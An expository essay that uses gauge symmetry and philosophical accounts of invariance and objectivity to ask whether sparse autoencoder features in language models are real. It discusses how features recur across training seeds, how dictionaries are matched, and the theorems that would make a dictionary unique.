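The same happens in electromagnetism, where the potential A_μ is redundant when we consider the field alone. Rovelli asks in *Why Gauge?* how a field that consisted only of F_μν could couple to charged matter. In the usual theory, the matter field's phase changes by λ when A_μ changes by ∂_μλ, and the two changes cancel in the coupling term, which is therefore gauge invariant even though neither A_μ nor the matter field is. Rovelli (2020), in *Gauge Is More Than Mathematical Redundancy*, adds that if we split a gauge system into two parts, the invariants of the parts contain less information than those of the whole.

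*The Meaning and Facets of `Symmetry' in Physics* (2026) explains that coupling two systems requires quantities that relate them to each other, such as the distance between them. We need gauge-variant quantities, such as positions or potentials, to describe the connected system only if we insist that every variable in the formula belong to one system or the other. In the example, the gap of 11 stays the same when we move all five ships together. So Rovelli's argument shows that the invariants of the separate parts are incomplete, but not that absolute positions are real.

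Teh (2013), in *Some Remarks on Rovelli's "Why Gauge?"*, accepts Rovelli's main point but argues that his ships differ in subtle ways from Yang–Mills theory and general relativity. Guay (2017), in *Why gauge?*, replies with an example from condensed-matter physics in which he thinks Rovelli's claim holds up better.

In the linear feature model, the product of a coefficient and a direction is a simple example of such a coupling. Suppose one team stores only coefficients, for directions of length one, and another stores only directions, without fixing their length. For the feature along (3,4) on input A, the first team has 10 and the second has (3,4). Multiplying them gives (30,40) instead of the correct (6,8). To combine their records correctly, the teams need to know how their units compare, which neither team has recorded.

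### Can we observe a symmetry?

Philosophers discuss a related question under the name "direct empirical significance". Their standard example is Galileo's ship. Someone in a closed cabin cannot tell whether the ship is at rest or moving steadily, but someone on the shore can. Brading and Brown (2004), in *Are Gauge Symmetry Transformations Observable?*, derive two conditions from it:

- transforming a part of the universe relative to the rest must make an observable difference;
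- within that part, everything must go on as before.

A uniform motion of the whole universe fails the first condition because nothing is left to compare it with. The observer need not look at the ship and the cabin at the same time. Brading and Brown mention that a moving ship might crash into rocks that a stationary ship would stay away from.

They argue that local gauge transformations never have observable effects. Field strengths do not change, and we cannot measure the overall phase of one system relative to another. If we try to transform only one of the two routes in a two-slit experiment, the potential either jumps at the border between the routes or changes smoothly. If it jumps, the relative phase of the routes is undefined. If it changes smoothly, we have made an ordinary gauge transformation of the whole system, which has no effect. A device that delays the wave on one route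 does shift the bands on the screen, but it changes the phase of one route relative to the other where they meet, while a gauge transformation changes both phases equally there.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace reject this conclusion in *Empirical consequences of symmetries* (2011). They point out that every global symmetry is a special case of a local one, so it can't be true that global symmetries have direct empirical significance and local ones never do. A symmetry applied to one part of a system has no observable consequences if it is "interior" to that part, which roughly means that it changes nothing at the part's boundary. Symmetries that aren't interior may have observable consequences. Charging Faraday's metal vessel is a plausible example, since it doesn't affect the objects inside but can be detected with an earthed wire.

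The disagreement persists. According to *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021), the philosopher Simon Friederich derived the traditional view from three simple assumptions that others have criticised, and later work by Gomes allows only global symmetries to have this kind of significance.

For a network we can avoid the disputed part of the question, because a reordering or rescaling of its units holds for all inputs at once. Take a network with one input u, two ReLU units with incoming weights (1,−1), outgoing weights (1,2), and no added constants. It computes

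max(0, u) + 2 max(0, −u),

which is 3 for u = 3 and 6 for u = −3. Treat the incoming weights and the units as the ship, and the outgoing weights as the shore. If we swap the incoming weights alone, the hidden layer still contains one unit that responds to positive inputs and one that responds to negative inputs, in the same way as before. But the output is now 6 for u = 3 and 3 for u = −3. Both of Brading and Brown's conditions hold. If we swap the outgoing weights as well, the difference disappears, as it does when the ship and the shore move together.

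The two halves can therefore be joined in two ways, and a complete description of each half without labels does not determine which way they are joined. This is a simple example of Rovelli's point. No unit has a privileged number, because only the pairing of incoming and outgoing weights matters.

### Averaging two copies of a network

Labels also matter when we combine two complete networks by averaging their weights, a common way to merge separately trained models. The network above has incoming weights (1,−1) and outgoing weights (1,2). Listing its units in the opposite order gives incoming weights (−1,1) and outgoing weights (2,1). The two networks compute the same function, but averaging their weights position by position gives incoming weights (0,0) and outgoing weights (1.5,1.5), so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

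Averaging the two networks' outputs would have been harmless, but averaging their weights goes wrong because it adds numbers that belong to different units. This is like subtracting the positions of two ships measured from different starting points. We can detect the swap by feeding both networks the inputs 3 and −3. The original's units give 3 and 0 on the first input, and 0 and 3 on the second. The copy's units give the same values in the opposite order. After we undo the swap, averaging the weights gives the original network.

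The correspondence between two complete networks follows from how their units respond to shared inputs, so we do not need any further fact about how the networks are "really" aligned. The case of the ships is different because we cannot find the distance between the two squadrons from measurements within them.

The scale and sign of the units also need to be aligned before averaging. Suppose the copy has the right order, but its first unit has incoming weight 4 and outgoing weight 1/4 instead of 1 and 1. The averages are 2.5 and 0.625, whose product is about 1.56 instead of 1, so the output for u = 3 rises from 3 to about 4.7. A reversed sign is worse with tanh units, because averaging weights of 1 and 1 with −1 and −1 gives zero.

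In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa popularized reordering the units of one trained network to match those of another before merging them. They trained image classifiers separately on CIFAR-10 and found that, if the networks were much wider than usual, aligning the units kept the error from rising along the straight line between the two sets of weights. This suggests that differences in order account for much of the rise in error otherwise seen between such networks, though it doesn't show that the two networks compute the same function. Reordering is not enough for transformers, because a continuous range of matrices can transform each attention head's weights without changing its output. François and Ravera cite recent work that uses rotations within attention heads to fuse models.

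Alignment cannot help if the networks solve a task in different ways. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on the "exclusive or" task, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Training produced six solutions that fall into two families, and the families compute different functions between and beyond the four training points. Two formulas show how this can happen:

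max(0, u₁ − u₂) + max(0, u₂ − u₁) and max(0, u₁ + u₂) − 2 max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1).

Both networks are correct on all four points. Their units can be paired in two ways. With either pairing, averaging the weights as they stand produces a network that outputs −0.25 on one of the inputs where the answer should be 1, and 0.75 on the input (1,1), where it should be 0.

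## Dictionaries that differ by more than relabelling

Aligning two networks before averaging their weights helps only if they solve the task in the same way. Similarly, if two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activation vectors found the same features, their dictionaries would differ only in the order, sign and scale of those features. In practice, the dictionaries share only some of their features.

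### Matching two dictionaries

To compare two dictionaries, researchers first divide each direction by its length, which removes the scale. The cosine between two directions is then their dot product. Where coefficients can be negative, researchers take the absolute value of the cosine, which removes the sign. To remove the order, they look for the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing without trying every one.

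Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour is simpler than one-to-one matching but can give a different answer. Suppose one run finds two directions in a plane, at 20° and −30° to the horizontal, and another finds two at 0° and 50°. Both directions from the first run are closest to 0°, with cosines of 0.94 and 0.87, so the one at 50° is left unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs 20° with 50° and −30° with 0°, because the cosines then total 0.87 + 0.87 = 1.73, compared with 0.94 + 0.17 = 1.11 for the other one-to-one pairing.

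The researchers then average the cosines of the pairs or count the pairs above a threshold. The usual threshold is 0.7, an angle of about 46°. This is far above chance, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With 768 dimensions, even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given one.

### Changing only the random seed

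An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features once by their directions and once by the rows of the encoder matrix, which determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

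Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Most pairs of features were either close copies or nearly unrelated.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35 per cent of the features in any one of the nine had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore be much more likely to recur than others.

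Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model could predict with 87 per cent accuracy which texts activated the feature. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to something else, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

The overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK autoencoders. A shared seed can produce misleading agreement. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every autoencoder in its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier finding of matching features in neighbouring layers depends on that shared seed.

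Song and colleagues report a more favourable result for TopK, an average cosine of 0.80 between matched directions on Pythia-160M. This average doesn't show what share of features matched, since it would also be 0.80 if 70 per cent of the pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest 0.4. The team also matched directions only, used a dictionary half as large on another part of the network, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each design. The two results are therefore compatible.

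Song and colleagues found more agreement on common features, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most common and 0.51 for the rarest. They also found TopK more consistent than the L1 design, contrary to Paulo and Belrose. Their L1 autoencoder had more features that were hardly ever active, which lowers an average over the whole dictionary.

### Stable and unstable features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each feature recurs. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. For each feature in a reference autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They used nearest neighbours instead of a one-to-one pairing, but checked that the two methods matched almost exactly the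 same features.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the runs, but few features were near that average. About half were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs) and roughly a tenth were unstable (at most 5 per cent). The average may exceed Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent partly because a feature could count as reappearing without its encoder row matching too.

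Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. One typical unstable feature was active on words beginning with "Tor", while a stable one was active on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable features.

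The team ablated some of the features and measured how much worse the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions became. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which more than makes up for the unstable features' lower frequency, but removing the unstable features still did much less damage. This may help to explain the instability, because training only weakly constrains the direction of a feature that barely affects the reconstruction error.

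Under 1 per cent of features in L1 autoencoders were unstable, but these autoencoders explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 89 per cent for TopK autoencoders with about as many active features. With longer training, the unstable share fell and levelled off at about 8 per cent, where it remained after ten billion tokens. Dictionary size had a less regular effect than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Quadrupling the number of features reduced the unstable share from 22 to 9 per cent on an early layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent on a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

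Recurrence can provide information about features that their descriptions do not. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, yet automatically generated descriptions of those features could still score well.

Combining several runs can also produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed the activation vectors almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. During this training, however, some features moved to directions that recur less often, which suggests these directions are useful for reconstruction.

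### Rotations within a block

Two potentials related by a gauge transformation give the same forces and phase factors. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds give different feature contributions, so they belong to different orbits. A researcher can ablate a feature for Supreme Court citations in one dictionary, but the other may have no such feature.

We could call the difference surplus if we enlarged the group, but the larger group would need its own justification, because we can always find one that relates the two dictionaries. For example, we could define a transformation that swaps these two dictionaries and leaves all others alone. This would be as contrived as the transformation in Dasgupta's example, which swapped a universe of one particle with a universe of ten.

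One candidate allows rotations within a block, meaning a few features that belong together. Suppose activation vectors have three entries. One run finds the directions (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and another finds (0.6,0.8,0), (−0.8,0.6,0) and (0,0,1).

| Input | Activation vector | Coefficients in the first run | Coefficients in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5,0,2) | (5,0,2) | (3,−4,2) |
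| 2 | (3,4,0) | (3,4,0) | (5,0,0) |

Each run reconstructs the vectors exactly with four non-zero coefficients. The absolute coefficients add up to 14 in both runs, so the L1 penalty is the same too. But the first feature, which is active on both inputs in both runs, contributes (5,0,0) to input 1 in the first run and (1.8,2.4,0) in the second run. The second feature is inactive on input 1 in the first run and on input 2 in the second run.

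What the runs share is the plane that the first two directions span, and the total contribution of the two features, which is (5,0,0) on input 1 and (3,4,0) on input 2. In general, let D_B contain the directions of a block and a_B their coefficients. Replacing

D_B by D_B R and a_B by R⁻¹a_B,

with R any rotation, leaves the block's contribution D_B a_B and its span unchanged. The single directions, coefficients and contributions all vary. Where we previously wrote X as a sum of rank-one matrices, we would now write it as a sum of one matrix per block, with a rank of at most the number of features in the block.

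Larger blocks leave less of the dictionary invariant. If a single block contained every feature, the only invariant would be the block's total contribution, which is the reconstruction itself. Anyone who proposes rotations as symmetries therefore has to say which features form a block and why.

### Evidence for a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence that unstable features share a span across runs. The directions of unstable features had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they spread over, of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features. The subspace that best fitted the unstable directions of one run fitted those of other runs almost as well. A simple classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their directions also worked about as well on other runs, although it was far from perfect on any of them.

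Unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same region of activation space from run to run. But a region of 450 dimensions is more than half the space, and if we allowed every rotation within it, hardly anything a dictionary specifies about these features would be invariant. The overlap between runs is also weak evidence for such a group of rotations, because stable features overlap too, and we would expect two dictionaries that fit the same vectors to cover similar regions.

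The team also built an artificial example with a much smaller block. The example had 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, and each data point was the sum of eight features. The autoencoders recovered the 80 other features almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the subspaces of the learned features were more similar than chance would predict.

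Training would barely distinguish between rotations in such a plane. If an autoencoder spaces 20 directions evenly around a circle, they are 18° apart, so any vector in the plane is within 9° of one of them. Representing the vector by that direction alone loses at most 2.4 per cent of its squared length, however the set of directions is rotated.

But rotation alone cannot explain the low rate of recurrence. Two such sets of directions would always match, because each direction in one would lie within 9° of a direction in the other, and the usual threshold is 46°. Even in the table above, the rotated directions match with absolute cosines of 0.8 and would count as shared. If Gerasimov and colleagues used their usual threshold here, the autoencoders must have mixed other directions into many of the features, or used very few features for the plane.

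Treating rotations within a block as symmetries requires more than a recurring span. Rotating the block of a trained dictionary by many different angles, and then finding the best sparse coefficients again, should not increase the error or the number of active features. The parts of the activation vectors that lie in the block should be spread evenly in all directions, like the round cloud formed by two independent Gaussian coefficients with equal variance. If we count the network's later layers among the facts, they should also respond in the same way to every direction in the block. Otherwise we would be concluding that the block has no preferred directions merely because we had not identified them.

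The artificial example fails the second of these tests. Gerasimov and colleagues selected the data points on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contributions of the stable features, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the learned features were, so the data contained information about the individual directions that the autoencoders had not extracted. The method requires knowing how many features the plane contains, so it would not work directly on a language model. The team says its results support one possible mechanism for unstable features in language models but don't show that it produces all of them.

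### Several valid decompositions

Language models may also have structure that no single list of directions captures. Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle. One dictionary could have directions for the middle of each month, and another could have directions for the start. Both would approximate every date with one or two active features, and neither would be more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Usha Bhalla and co-workers for the view that concepts with several dimensions can have many valid sets of features. In this example, both dictionaries would describe the same circle, which is more specific than the plane that contains it.

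Paulo and Belrose draw the broader conclusion that an autoencoder's features are one useful way of dividing up activation space, into categories that can be divided further, and not a complete list of the features the network uses. Their experiments fit this view but don't establish it, since autoencoders would also learn different features if there were a single correct list and training often failed to find it.

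### Wrong assumptions

The theorems about sparse coefficients assume that we know the number of features. Song and colleagues tested what happens when we don't, using artificial data. Autoencoders with 160 features for 80 true ones recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average cosine between runs was only 0.77. The extra features allowed several good candidates for the same true feature, and different runs ended up with different ones. With 80 features for 800 true ones, each run recovered a different selection, and the averages fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

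The assumption that coefficients are non-negative can also be wrong. Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with both positive and negative coefficients. A TopK autoencoder would need 8,192 features, one for each sign of each direction, but it had 4,096. The average cosine similarity between its dictionaries from different runs was 0.61. AbsTopK, which allows negative coefficients, raised this to 0.94.

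The remaining disagreement came mostly from the encoder, which computes the coefficients in a single step. Nelson and colleagues replaced it with one that revises the coefficients five times, and added a penalty on features that point in similar directions and are likely to be active together. The average cosine was then 0.999, and two runs agreed on 99.7 per cent of the active features. In this test, correcting the assumptions and the encoder removed almost all of the disagreement.

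They also prove a theorem that allows for imperfect reconstruction. It requires that, for any two inputs, combinations of the features that occur on either one approximately preserve lengths, so that the squared length of Dz differs from that of the coefficient vector z by at most a fraction δ. For perpendicular directions of length one, δ is 0. For (0.6,0.8) and (1,0), whose cosine is 0.6, δ is also 0.6, because the coefficients (1,1) give a squared length of 3.2 instead of 2. The theorem also requires features to occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. If two autoencoders meet these conditions and both have a small reconstruction error, their dictionaries and coefficients nearly agree up to order and sign, and the difference shrinks to zero as the error does.

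Unlike the spark condition, this one concerns only combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate δ for a trained autoencoder.

### Failed optimisation

A uniqueness theorem applies to dictionaries that already fit the data, and it doesn't imply that training will find one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between dictionaries trained from different seeds to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. They suspect that TopK makes this worse, because a coefficient jumps to zero when it is no longer among the k largest.

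Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether training has finished. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, when computing power is limited, the error can appear to have settled while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5 per cent of what random dictionaries would give. But stopping too early can't fully explain the differences between dictionaries for GPT-2, where some features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

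Chen and colleagues prove that their training procedure recovers all the true features if the activation vectors are sparse sums with non-negative coefficients and certain further conditions hold. The procedure controls how often each feature is active by adjusting the constant that the encoder adds, lowering it if the feature is active too often and raising it if the feature is almost never active. For language models, they divide the features into groups with different target frequencies, for example a tenth of all inputs for the first group, halving with each later group. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, they report more consistent features than with TopK at a comparable reconstruction error. The proof does not cover this result, because it concerns the basic procedure and an idealised source of data.

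The improvements on artificial data carried over only partly to a real network. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found an average cosine between runs of 0.81 for TopK, 0.87 for AbsTopK, and 0.80 for their five-step encoder design. After matching, two TopK runs shared roughly 23 of the 40 features active on an input, two AbsTopK runs shared 31, and two runs of the five-step design shared 22. The five-step design still had the lowest reconstruction error of the three.

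Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, but their results are also compatible with a failure of the linear feature model. Their theorem guarantees close agreement only when the error is small. The lowest error was about 15 per cent of the squared length of the activation vectors, so the theorem gives little reason to expect close agreement here. If Pythia's activation vectors are not sums of 40 features from a fixed list of 4,096, a more flexible encoder may find more ways to approximate them. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether better training makes the runs converge on one dictionary or leaves several that fit equally well.

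## Does invariance show that a feature is real?

Suppose training improved until every run found the same dictionary up to order, sign and scale. The features' contributions would then be the same in every run, just as every permissible choice of the electric potential gives the same electric field. Most physicists regard the field as real, which might suggest that the features are real too.

Even if nothing that varies under a symmetry were real, some invariant quantities might not be real either. The claim that invariance shows a feature is real therefore needs its own defence.

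### Objectivity as invariance

Hermann Weyl wrote that "Objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms" (quoted in Log24's *Invariances and objectivity*, 2002). An automorphism is a transformation, such as a rotation of a sphere, that maps a structure onto itself and preserves the relations in it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of objectivity on this idea in his book *Invariances* (2001). He began with three marks of an objective fact: we can get at it from different angles, people can agree about it, and it holds whatever anyone believes or wishes. He claimed that invariance explains all three. One of his examples comes from special relativity. One observer may find two events 5 years and 3 light-years apart, while another, moving relative to the first, finds them 4 years apart and in the same place. Both get the same result if they subtract the square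 of the distance from the square of the time and take the square root, since √(25 − 9) = √(16 − 0) = 4. Nozick argued that physicists treat this combination as more objective than the separate times and distances.

Colin McGinn objected in The New York Review of Books that in relativity times and distances depend on a frame of reference, not on anyone's mind. Different people can measure them and agree on the results, so they have all of Nozick's marks of objectivity. He added that almost any property is invariant under some change. Carrying a bottle across a room changes its position but not its shape, and denting it where it stands does the reverse, yet its shape and position are equally objective.

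McGinn accepts Nozick's point about temperature scales. An object has a temperature of 60 only relative to a scale we choose, so the number belongs to our system of description. The same is true of a feature's coefficient. But when psychologists measure a person's mental states, facts about those states also survive a change of scale, and these facts are subjective by Nozick's own criteria. Surviving a change of scale is therefore not enough for objectivity in Nozick's sense.

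Debs and Redhead defended a more careful version in *Objectivity, invariance, and convention* (2007). Sebastian Lutz and Stephan Hartmann reconstruct the argument in *A new perspective on objectivity and conventionalism* (Nounou, Dorato and colleagues, 2010), a symposium on the book. Their reconstruction starts from the intuition that objective facts are the same from any perspective. Physicists view things by representing them, so a fact that appears the same under every representation should be objective. Debs and Redhead infer that a property of a structure is objective if the structure's automorphisms leave it unchanged.

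They do not think every objective property must be invariant, since the identity of individual objects might be objective and yet vary. They therefore define a narrower notion, "perspectival objectivity". It covers only relational properties, and only transformations that we can interpret as changes of perspective and that generalise to new cases. Changing the order, sign or scale of features is a change of perspective in this sense, because it redescribes a network without altering it.

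Structural realists draw a conclusion about what exists, or at least about what we can know. Stemeroff (2022) reports the reasoning for the modest version, about knowledge, which is that the central role of group theory in physics seems to limit our knowledge of reality to its structure, up to isomorphism. The bolder version, ontic structural realism, holds that relations are at least as basic as the things they relate, or even that there are no individual things.

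### The argument applied to features

For features, the argument from invariance has three premises:

1. A feature's contributions are the same in every adequate description of the activation vectors.
2. Whatever is the same in every adequate description comes from the network, not from our way of describing it.
3. Whatever comes from the network is real.

It would follow that features are real, if we identify them with their contributions rather than with particular directions and coefficients.

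The contributions are the same only in descriptions that differ by order, sign and scale. To show that they come from the network, we would have to compare every description that fits the network equally well, including those with other dictionaries, so the argument works only if no other dictionary is adequate.

The directions (1,0) and (0,1) fit our example exactly, as (3,4) and (1,0) do, but they divide input A into (6,0) and (0,8) instead of (6,8) and (0,0). Both sets of contributions are invariant under changes of order, sign and scale, so invariance gives us no reason to prefer either. The dictionary with (3,4) is sparser, with four non-zero coefficients on the three inputs instead of five, but we should prefer it for that only if we have reason to think that the network's real features are the sparse ones.

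### Cheap invariants

Invariants are also easy to construct. If we add the contributions of two unrelated features, such as "muddy footprint" and "tax return", on every input, the result does not depend on the order, sign or scale of either feature, but nobody would call the sum a feature.

The sum generally has rank two, so it would fail a requirement that a feature's contributions all be multiples of one direction. But we can construct other invariants that meet this requirement. Suppose that coefficients cannot be negative, and that on some text "muddy footprint" contributes (3,4) and "tax return" contributes (0,2). Multiplying the direction of "muddy footprint" by the length of the "tax return" contribution gives 2 × (0.6,0.8) = (1.2,1.6). Doing this for every text gives an invariant that has rank one and is exactly as sparse as "tax return".

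This hybrid fails because it doesn't belong to a set of contributions that add up to the activation vector. The two real contributions add up to (3,6), but replacing (0,2) with the hybrid gives (4.2,5.6). So the features are special because a few of them at a time add up to each activation vector. Their invariance follows from this, but many worthless quantities are invariant too.

Invariants are easy to construct in physics too. The sum of the magnetic field strengths in Paris and Rome is gauge invariant, but no physicist considers it a basic quantity. Physicists value the field at each point for reasons other than invariance, such as its role in Maxwell's equations.

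Lutz and Hartmann raise a deeper problem with the argument that Nounou and colleagues discuss. We can make any property invariant by including it in the structure whose automorphisms we consider. Their example is a graduate student's office furniture. We could treat it as two objects, a chair and a desk, one lighter than the other, or as a collection of legs, backs and surfaces, some belonging to the chair and some to the desk. The furniture does not determine which structure to use.

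We can do the same for features by including the vector (3,4) in the structure as the official unit for its feature. Only descriptions that use this unit then remain, and the coefficient 2 on input A becomes invariant. Debs and Redhead acknowledge the problem and choose structures that prove fruitful and generalise well, but they admit that these tests are fallible.

### Larger groups, fewer invariants

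Invariance depends on the group, and a larger group leaves fewer invariants. In the table, each row also allows the changes in the rows above it.

| Changes allowed | What stays the same for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Order, sign and scale of features | Each feature's contributions, such as (6,8) on A |
| Any dictionary that reproduces the vectors | The activation vectors (6,8), (5,0) and (2,4) |
| Any invertible linear map of activation space | Linear relations, such as C = ½A − ⅕B |
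| Any smooth, reversible map of activation space | The three vectors are distinct |

The last row has a serious motive, which is that an account of how a network works should not depend on the coordinates in which we write its activations. We could apply any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, and the network's output would stay the same on every input as long as the next layer undid the change before its usual computation. We can call this coordinate freedom.

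Features are not invariant under coordinate freedom, because a smooth, reversible change of coordinates need not preserve addition. Suppose we replace each entry t of an activation vector with t + t³, which is smooth and reversible. The vector (2,4) becomes (10,68). Its two contributions, (3,4) and (−1,0), become (30,68) and (−2,0). These add up to (28,68), so the activation vector is no longer the sum of its contributions.

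Two kinds of structure do survive. One is the number of independent quantities that a layer passes on. In our earlier example, the score x₁ + 2x₂ depends on a single combination of the two entries, so one number is enough to determine it in any coordinates. The other is topology, the properties of a shape that stretching and bending cannot change. Activation vectors with the same score form a straight line. If the score instead depended on the distance from the origin, they would form a circle. A smooth, reversible map can bend the line but cannot close it into a circle.

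If we may choose any coordinates, we can always find some in which every layer's computation looks sparse, so finding them gives us no evidence about the network.

We could go further still and allow every one-to-one mapping of the world onto itself, smooth or not. Only logical relations would then be invariant. Suppes cites this classical result in *Invariance, Symmetry and Meaning*, and it goes back to the logicians Adolf Lindenbaum and Alfred Tarski. If invariance under the largest group were the test of reality, the electric field would fail, along with almost everything else.

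So we need a reason to stop at a particular group, and the network's structure gives us part of one. Its layers multiply vectors by matrices and add the results, and its activation functions act on each entry separately, so addition matters to what the network does. We can also read its activations directly, and no layer of the actual network undoes a change of coordinates. These facts are a good reason to reject the last row of the table.

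But later layers receive the same x however we divide it up, and no step in the network checks whether the coefficients are sparse or independent. We get from the second row of the table to the first only by assuming sparsity or independence. The contributions are invariant if that assumption is right, but we cannot then use their invariance as evidence for it.

The philosopher John Earman reaches a similar view of invariance in physics. In *Laws, Symmetry, and Symmetry Breaking; Invariance, Conservation Principles, and Objectivity*, he sees great merit in Nozick's theme, but treats invariance as a necessary condition relative to a theory. A quantity counts as genuine according to a theory only if the theory's gauge transformations leave it unchanged. He adds that the condition is useless unless we can identify those transformations.

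Physicists have a general method for identifying surplus structure in a theory. It applies to theories whose equations follow from an action principle, which selects the possible histories of a system by requiring a quantity called the action to be stationary. If transformations that involve arbitrary functions of space and time leave the action unchanged, Emmy Noether's second theorem implies that the theory has fewer independent equations than unknowns. We can then treat solutions related by these transformations as descriptions of the same situation. Under this method, the electric and magnetic fields in Maxwell's theory count as genuine and the potentials do not.

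In general relativity, the same method implies that all genuine quantities are constant in time, and that even the curvature at a given point of spacetime is not genuine. Some physicists and philosophers conclude that the method has gone wrong. Earman thinks we should try to accommodate the result, and suggests that the success or failure of quantum theories of gravity built on it could help settle the matter. So even in physics, people can dispute which transformations are only changes of description.

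The method does not apply to features, because the equation x = Da does not come from an action principle and changes to order, sign and scale involve no arbitrary functions. The group of these changes comes from identification theorems that rely on assumptions about the coefficients, so the case that features are real can only be as strong as the evidence for these assumptions.

### Comparison with the electric field

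Physicists have several reasons besides gauge invariance for believing in the electric field, and we can ask how features fare on each.

In a region without holes, the field strength is a complete set of invariants, and the contributions are a complete set for features. But all the potentials that physicists consider adequate for such a region give the same field, while dictionaries trained from different seeds give different contributions, so each dictionary has its own complete set.

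**Independent detection.** In 1888 Heinrich Hertz detected electromagnetic waves travelling freely through space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers often cite this as the crucial experiment in favour of fields and against theories in which charges act on each other directly at a distance. The experiment supported the idea that electromagnetic effects travel continuously at a constant speed, but it was not evidence for the potential.

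The closest equivalent for a feature is agreement with a fact that was not used to find it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how networks work internally, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report that a single autoencoder feature was more accurate than the official labels on a standard test of whether English sentences are acceptable. They add that, more often, no small set of features corresponds to a given useful concept. Researchers can also look for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors, but probes detect correlations and do not show that the network uses the concept.

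Maxwell's equations can be written with only the field strength, the charges and the currents. The equations that govern a network use activation vectors and weights, and features appear in them only if we put them there. A matrix acts on each feature's contribution separately, but a ReLU unit does not. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes max(0, x₁ − 2.5). On input C, the activation vector is (2,4), the sum of the feature contributions (3,4) and (−1,0). The unit gives 0 for the whole vector, but if we apply it to each contribution separately, it gives 0.5 and 0, which add up to 0.5. So the unit's effect on one feature's contribution depends on which other features are present. Maxwell's equations are linear, so the field of each charge develops independently and the total field is the sum of these fields.

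We could still replace the activation vectors with the sums of the features' contributions and see how well the network works. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI researchers did this in GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. In other experiments, a linear function of the activation vector predicted much of what an autoencoder missed, so the features found so far leave out something systematic.

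**Response to intervention.** If we place a charge in an electric field, it accelerates, and if we change the charges on the plates, the field changes. Anthropic's experiments with ablating and doubling features indicated that they respond to a similar test. Sharkey and colleagues count successful steering as support for the claim that networks represent some concepts as directions. But adding almost any vector to x will change something, even if the vector is the sum of the directions for "muddy footprint" and "tax return". Interventions therefore show that a direction affects later layers, but not that it is one of the network's units. According to the review, work based on theories of causation has not yet produced a standard set of causal units either.

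We can find the electric field between two charged plates by dividing the voltage by the distance or by measuring the force on a small charge, and the two methods agree. Most of the evidence for neural network features comes instead from comparing runs of a single method, and even these agree only in part, with an overlap as low as 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier studies in which over 90 per cent of features recurred between runs on GPT-2, but those autoencoders used the L1 penalty and had smaller dictionaries. Even perfect agreement between runs could result from a shared bias.

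Other changes to the method also change the features. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on text formatted as conversations have one. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, several specific features may replace one general feature. Sometimes a feature such as "starts with the letter L" is inactive on "lion" because a separate feature for that word is active instead.

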